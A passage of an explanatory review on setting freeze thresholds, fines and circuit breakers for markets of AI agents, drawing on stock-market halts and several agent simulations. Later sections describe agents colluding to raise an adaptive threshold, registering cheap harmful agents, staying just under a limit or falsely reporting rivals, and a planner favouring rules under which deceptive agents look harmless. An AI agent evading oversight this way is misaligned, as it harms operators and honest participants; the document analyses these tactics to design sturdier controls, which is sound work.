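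The market in the model stays closed for the rest of the day, as China's did after a 7% fall. The 15-minute pause at 5% did less harm by itself, but traders who returned from it knew that another fall of two percentage points would stop them from trading until the next day.

The magnet effect also makes it hard to choose a threshold from past prices. Before a circuit breaker exists, nobody sells to get out before it halts trading, so a regulator using old data will underestimate how often it will trigger. Chen and colleagues warn that the regulator may then set the threshold much too tight.

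Two days of trading in China cannot establish that the breaker caused the second fall. The market was already dropping, and the bad news or fear that caused the first 5% fall could also have caused the next 2%. Vereckey's article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes broader evidence from US stock-index futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market got closer to the threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, but a market close to its threshold has also just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility even without a breaker.

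### The case for halts and the US experience in 2020

*Critical Market Crashes* explains that a halt gives brokers time to contact clients and collect the extra money needed to cover possible losses. It also gives investors time to find out why prices are falling. CFA Institute (2016) cites a study by Draus and Van Achter, which found that a circuit breaker improved stability and overall welfare if regulators tuned it to sudden shortages of buyers or sellers.

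In the published version of the magnet-effect model (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. A halt blocks useful trades if investors trade mainly to share risk, but it can protect them from their own speculation if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

Before 3:25 p.m., US trading now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from its previous close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the market reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days but never reached 13%. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, since traders returning from a pause were still far from the next one. But the market might not have fallen much further on those days under any rule.

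Hui Chen, one of the model's developers, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the threshold in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts. Prices were reacting to important news, as they should. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the size of a price fall alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in a mathematical model, that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect.

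Chen also recommends wider thresholds for markets that are naturally more volatile, such as China's. If daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% fall is five standard deviations from normal and should be very rare. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, the same fall is only two standard deviations, and a 5% threshold will stop trading on many days when nothing is wrong.

### Price limits in an artificial market

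Many Asian exchanges also use price limits, which keep individual orders within a set distance of a recent price without stopping trade. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, tested the two rules in a simulated market where 1,000 agents traded one stock with a constant true value of 10,000. For 30,000 time steps, the program turned 15% of orders into mistaken sales at the highest price any buyer offered. As prices fell, some agents sold to limit their losses.

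Both rules had a size and a time span. With a size of 100 and a span of 10,000, for example, orders had to be within 100 of the price 10,000 steps earlier. The price limit moved any order outside that range to its edge, while the breaker stopped all orders for a time once the price itself reached the edge. The table shows how far the price fell below its true value, averaged over 100 runs.

| Size | Time span | Size ÷ span | Fall with price limit | Fall with breaker |
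|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 302 | 207 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 315 | 315 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 408 | 407 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 1,419 | 1,061 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 2,054 | 2,054 |

The fastest sustained fall that a rule allows is roughly the size divided by the span. At 100 per 10,000 steps, the price can fall by about 300 while the mistaken orders last, which is close to the simulated result. Without either rule, the price fell by about 0.052 per step, so the loosest setting in the table had no effect.

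Earlier work by Mizuta and others adds three conditions. The span must be shorter than the period of mistaken orders. The size must be smaller than the fall the operator wants to prevent, but larger than the price's ordinary variation over the span. This lower bound works like a deadband because it keeps the rule from interfering with normal trading.

The breaker did better than the price limit at short time spans because unfilled orders stayed in the market for 10,000 steps. With a shorter span, the limit moved down before old sell orders expired, so they piled up at many prices. Buyers had to fill all of them before the price could recover. Mizuta and Yagi tried cancelling orders outside the range instead of moving them, which nearly closed the gap for the first setting in the table. For a size of 100 and a span of 2,000, the breaker still did better, but by 247 instead of 427.

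These results favour strict settings for two reasons that may not hold in a real market. Every large fall in the simulation started with mistaken orders, so stopping it was always right, and the researchers did not count the value of trades that the rules prevented. The agents also never sold early to avoid a halt. Mizuta and Yagi acknowledge that they left out this early selling, known as the magnet effect, and they limit their support for circuit breakers to cases of mistaken orders in individual stocks.

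The simulated breaker worked because the mistaken orders ran out while trading was stopped. A pause is more useful if the cause of a price fall is likely to pass before trading resumes. In China, the selling continued after the 15-minute pause.

### Misread behaviour and changed behaviour

Damping failed because routers counted a normal search for a new path as instability. Routers searched the same way whether or not a neighbour was calculating scores, so Pelsser and colleagues could compare limits by calculating scores without acting on them. RFC 7196 suggests that manufacturers offer this as a test mode.

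The same kind of test would have misled China's regulators, because traders have no reason to sell ahead of a halt that will not happen. It would have measured how often prices fell by 5% without a circuit breaker, the figure that Chen and colleagues warn against using.

Raising the threshold helps routers and stock markets for different reasons. A higher limit lets a working route collect penalty points during a search without exceeding the limit. In a stock market, a wider threshold makes prices less likely to reach the range where traders start to sell early, but that range moves with the threshold, so the magnet effect can still appear in a severe enough fall.

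Damping can also be manipulated. RFC 7196 notes that an attacker can fake instability to make routers ignore a victim's route. Higher limits make this slightly harder, but a week of recorded scores cannot show how many attackers would try it once routers enforced them.

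## Ways of choosing the numbers

An operator can assign a weight to each kind of mistake, try many settings in a simulation, solve a mathematical model, use a program to search for good settings, or adjust the settings once the market is running. Recorded scores are enough to compare limits for routers, but other agents may behave differently when a setting changes.

### Pricing the two kinds of error

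Suppose an operator scores agents for harmfulness and freezes any agent above a threshold *t*. Good agents average 0.25 and bad ones 0.45. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one agent in ten is bad. If freezing a good agent costs *A* and missing a bad one costs *B*, the expected loss per agent is

0.9 × *A* × (share of good agents above *t*) + 0.1 × *B* × (share of bad agents below *t*)

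Raising the threshold slightly spares some good agents and lets some bad ones through. The loss is smallest where these two effects cancel out, which gives

*t* = 0.35 + 0.05 × ln(9 × *A* / *B*)

The 0.35 is the midpoint between the two averages, the 0.05 is the variance (0.01) divided by the gap between the averages (0.2), and the 9 is the number of good agents for each bad one. The last two columns of the table are for a market of 1,000 agents, 100 of them bad.

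| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false freeze | Best threshold | Good agents frozen | Bad agents missed | Number of good agents frozen | Number of bad agents frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2% | 54% | 16 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 6% | 33% | 55 | 67 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 16% | 16% | 143 | 84 |
| 27 | 0.30 | 33% | 6% | 293 | 94 |

If missing a bad agent does as much harm as freezing a good one, the best threshold misses more than half of the bad agents, because catching more of them would mean freezing too many good ones. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrongful freeze, most of the agents frozen at the best threshold are good.

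To use the formula, the operator has to assign a loss to each mistake, which means deciding whose losses count. In the spreadsheet market, freezing an honest seller for one job destroys 9 credits of value. Failing to freeze a cheat moves 10 credits from the buyer to the cheat. If the operator ignores the cheat's gain, the two mistakes lose about the same amount and the best threshold is about 0.45. If the operator counts the gain, it cancels the buyer's loss, so failing to freeze a cheat seems harmless and the formula gives no reason to freeze anyone.

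A better score can help more than a better threshold. If the spread in scores comes from luck rather than lasting differences between agents, collecting four times as much evidence per agent would halve the standard deviation to 0.05. If freezing a good agent does as much harm as missing a bad one, the best threshold would then be about 0.38. It would freeze 0.5% of good agents and miss 7% of bad ones, cutting the total loss by more than four-fifths.

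The operator also needs scores from agents it already knows to be good or bad, and must allow for repeated checks. With a 2% false-positive rate per check, a good agent has about a 30% chance of being frozen at least once in 20 checks, if errors are independent across checks. The formula takes the scores as given, so it doesn't account for agents changing their behavior once they learn the threshold.

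### Parameter sweeps

A sweep runs a simulation at many settings, so it can include agents that react to the settings. The results are only as good as the simulated agents, and each setting needs enough runs to separate its effect from random variation. SWARM's audit sweep used five seeds per setting, and welfare had a standard deviation of about 12. The sweep would have needed about 90 seeds per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5. Fewer are enough if the operator uses the same seeds at every setting and random variation affects the settings in similar ways.

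Plotting welfare against harm for each setting lets the operator discard any setting that has both lower welfare and higher harm than another. In SWARM's breaker sweep, this eliminates the thresholds 0.20 and, narrowly, 0.50. To choose between 0.35 and the looser thresholds, the operator still has to decide how to weigh harm against welfare.

Runs also have to be long enough for agents to adjust. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated 100 language-model agents for up to 26 weeks. Over two weeks, about the length of most such studies, the distribution of wealth seemed almost constant, although it was still changing. The agents were also slow to react to incentives. When the researchers multiplied tourist demand by 12, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages barely changed and only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items ever changed price. In a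 simulation like this, a fine might appear to have no effect because the agents had not adjusted to it.

A sweep also can't show how well a rule works if the rule never takes effect. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) simulated 100 scripted agents that voted on which entries to accept into a shared knowledge base. Repeated violations within 50 rounds were supposed to lead to a warning, then limits on activity, suspension and finally a ban. Johnson ran two scenarios, one with 40% honest agents and one with 25%, each for 500 rounds with 30 seeds. No agent received any sanction in either scenario, and the published results were identical with sanctions turned off.

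Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have made sanctions unnecessary by giving troublemakers' votes less weight, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient. The runs don't show which explanation is right. Varying the length of suspensions in this simulation would have produced a flat line, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that the length does not matter.

The published tables are misleading because they report that 3.3% of honest and malfunctioning agents were wrongly sanctioned in the first scenario and 6.8% in the second. Johnson calls both rates acceptable. But the rates are the same with sanctions turned off, when they should be zero, so they must measure something other than wrongful sanctions. Counting how often a rule fires, and on whom, would expose this kind of problem. The operator can then tighten the rule until it starts to catch bad agents, then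 until it catches many honest ones, and test mainly the settings between those two points.

### Solving for the best incentive

Some models are simple enough to solve without simulation. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population of *N* players. A cooperator gives up *c* so that another player gains *b*, and a defector does nothing. An institution spends θ either on rewarding each cooperator, which raises the cooperator's payoff by *a* × θ, or on punishing each defector, which lowers the defector's payoff by the same amount. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and β sets how strongly they respond to differences in payoff.

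Without an incentive, defectors earn *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) more than cooperators. With 100 players, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, the incentive that closes this gap is 1.02 / 0.8, or about 1.28. The smallest incentive that achieves a long-run cooperation rate of ω is

θ = [*c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) + ln(ω / (1 − ω)) / (β × (*N* − 1))] / *a*

Raising cooperation to 90% takes a reward barely above 1.28 if players respond strongly (β = 10), but 4.05 if they respond weakly (β = 0.01). The institution loses a fifth of what it spends, so large rewards can use up most of the value that cooperation creates. The table shows the long-run average for weakly responsive players. It assumes that they rarely try a new strategy, so almost always either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Welfare is the players' payoffs minus the institution's spending.

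| Reward per cooperator | Share of time everyone cooperates | Welfare per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.8 (best for welfare) | 60% | 0.39 |
| 4.05 (cheapest way to reach 90%) | 90% | 0.17 |

An operator who aimed for 90% cooperation at the lowest cost would leave the group worse off than with no reward. But if *a* is greater than 1, for instance because a reward gives an agent access to something worth more to the agent than it costs to provide, welfare can keep rising as the reward increases well beyond the cheapest one that meets the target.

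Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best incentive is either zero or, when players respond strongly, near the value that closes the payoff gap. They often found that the best level of punishment was zero, and they had to set the benefit of cooperation at 25 times its cost to show a positive optimum. They conclude that rewards usually improve welfare more than punishment does.

This conclusion depends on how they measure welfare. They add up payoffs only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so the measure favours incentives that keep the population mixed for a long time. It also leaves out the main advantage of punishment, which is that nobody has to impose it once everyone complies. With the strongly responsive players above, a penalty just over 1.28 would lead to lasting cooperation and a welfare of nearly 1 per player. A reward of the same size would give about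 0.74, because the institution has to keep paying it. The model also assumes that cooperators are never punished by mistake. With false positives, the penalty would keep reducing welfare too, but this conclusion is still a weak argument for setting penalties at zero.

To apply such a formula, an operator would need to know the agents' payoffs and estimate β from their reactions to earlier changes. In the model, all players have the same incentive and any two can meet, whereas real agents differ in what they gain from cheating and often deal with regular partners.

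### A planner that learns while agents adapt

If the best setting depends on how agents respond, a program can search for it as they respond. The *AI Economist*, an earlier series of studies, trained a planner by trial and error to set income taxes in a simulated economy, and improved welfare compared with fixed tax schedules. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the planner and the workers.

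In the main setup, 100 workers chose how many hours a week to work, and the planner set the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. At the end of each "tax year", the planner used the workers' incomes and welfare, along with the best rates it had found so far, to change each rate by up to 20 percentage points. Welfare was the sum of workers' utilities, with more weight on lower earners.

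The planner did much better when it gave workers time to adjust.

| Steps per tax year | Welfare, as a share of the best achievable |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 65% |
| 64 | 85% |
| 128 | 90% |
| 256 | 90% |

Workers took about 120 steps to settle after a change, so a planner that changed the rates sooner was judging each tax schedule by behaviour left over from the previous one. An operator who tightens a fine every few days could make the same mistake. Runs with longer tax years also lasted longer, but the planner had a similar number of chances to change the rates (between 23 and 47), so the extra length probably does not explain the improvement.

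The planner's final rates gave 93% more welfare than actual US federal rates. A grid search over small changes to the planner's solution then raised the gain to 114%. In a simpler economy with three brackets, a standard formula from tax economics also beat the planner when it started from the planner's solution. A language model may therefore be most useful for finding a promising region, which an ordinary sweep can then search more carefully.

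The 93% figure depends partly on the workers' prompts. Each worker had a persona with opinions about tax, such as an entrepreneur who saw high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers lost much of their utility when they judged the rates unsatisfactory, so some of the gain came from satisfying these opinions. Karten and colleagues also used only one small model and kept every worker's skill fixed.

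A planner that sets taxes could adjust fines and inspection rates in the same way. Violations are less frequent than working hours, so each setting would need a longer trial. The planner would also optimise whatever measure of harm the operator gave it, so with a score like SWARM's, it could favour rules under which deceptive agents look harmless.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third got about 25% less utility. Agents that set their own sanctions could disadvantage a minority in a similar way.

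### Adjusting settings during operation

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose limiting what agents can decide in a market run by programs on a blockchain, with up to 1,000 agents belonging to different owners. Agents vote on the budget, deadline and quality standard for each job. People set the numbers used to judge agents, so an agent cannot vote to make its own bad record fade faster. These numbers include the retention factor for reputation, the minimum deposit and the threshold for freezing an agent.

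A human adjudicator has to sign any change to the numbers reserved for people and publish a justification. The panel of adjudicators needs at least five members to decide, and members cannot rule on agents they have an interest in. Some numbers also have a fixed range. For example, the number that controls how much reputation affects pay can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At the default of 0.5, an agent with the lowest reputation earns 25% less than a neutral one and an agent with the highest earns 25% more.

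*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, divides control in a similar way. A safety and operations board can change settings such as confidence cutoffs and the length of monitoring periods, but the software rejects any value outside a declared range. Some rules, such as the requirement to log every decision, can change only with approval from the institution's governing body.

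Ranges and signatures prevent extreme or secret changes, but a permitted value can still be bad. In Ruan and Zhang's worked example, the market takes in about $51,000 a month under the default settings and pays out $98,700, almost all of it in bonuses for agents with good reputations. Halving the effect of reputation on pay would leave a surplus of about $800. But $31,000 of the income comes from deposits that agents forfeit when jobs fail. If the failure rate fell from 5% to 4%, the market would lose about $6,200 of that income and be in deficit again. An operator that depends on forfeited deposits therefore has a reason to keep its rules strict even after they have reduced failures.

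Ruan and Zhang published the AgentCity design without experimental results. Their planned main experiment runs each of four versions of the market with ten seeds. They calculate that this is enough to detect only very large differences, of at least 1.5 standard deviations, so the experiment could show whether the whole system helps, but not whether a retention factor of 0.90 is better than 0.95.

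Some operators may prefer to adjust settings automatically, which creates new ways to cheat. Suppose a program resets the freeze threshold every week to 0.20 above the average harm score. If all agents average 0.25, the threshold is 0.45. If half of them let their scores rise to 0.40, the average rises to 0.325 and the threshold to about 0.53. By behaving worse together, the agents can do more harm before being frozen. One owner could also raise the average by registering many cheap, harmful agents. The operator can prevent this by basing the threshold on a sample of agents whose work it has checked itself.

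Automatic adjustment can also bring back bad agents that an earlier threshold deterred. In the threshold example with equal costs, if the share of bad agents fell from 10% to 2%, the best threshold would rise from 0.46 to about 0.54, where the breaker misses 83% of bad agents. If the old threshold had kept the other bad agents away, many would return, and the program would tighten the rule again. Limiting how far and how often the threshold can move would slow this cycle, but to stop it the operator has to estimate how many bad agents would come back.

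### A testing sequence

The operator should first measure how often the rule would punish honest agents. It can do this by calculating scores without acting on them and comparing them with work it has checked by hand. If 300 independent checks of honest agents produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. These checks should cover different kinds of agents and jobs, because copies of a single agent could all pass or fail for the same reason.

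Past decisions can also be used to test a setting. Johnson replayed 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate corrections to posts. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, giving more weight to raters with good records matched the official outcome 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. For notes with over 200 ratings, this weighting did worse, at 95.0% against 98.2%. A setting that helps when evidence is scarce may therefore do harm when there is plenty. The overall averages, 98.9% against 99.1%, would have hidden this difference.

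The operator should begin enforcement with a high threshold and short suspensions, then tighten one setting at a time. A strict start can be hard to reverse. In Clark and colleagues' model, a population that began with everyone excluded recovered only partly under a more lenient rule. The exception is actions that could do serious, irreversible damage, which the operator should block from the start if it can recognise them in time.

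Each time the operator plans to tighten a setting, it can first test the new value on agents that weren't used to choose it. If it tuned a fine using two language models, it should try the fine on a third, with different instructions. Some of the test agents should know the rule and try to profit from it by staying just under the threshold, starting again under a new name or falsely reporting rivals. The test has to run long enough for the agents to learn, as the tax years in Karten and colleagues' work did.

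Harm to good agents should be recorded separately, because total losses can fall while that harm rises. If missing a bad agent counts as nine times the loss of freezing a good one, moving the threshold from 0.46 to 0.35 cuts the total loss by over 40% but freezes nine times as many good agents. New agents are likely to be harmed most, since their scores rest on less evidence. At a threshold of 0.35, a good agent whose score has a standard deviation of 0.1 has a 16% chance of being frozen at each check. With four times as much evidence, the chance is about 2%. The operator could therefore give new agents a higher threshold and limit them to small jobs until their scores are more reliable.
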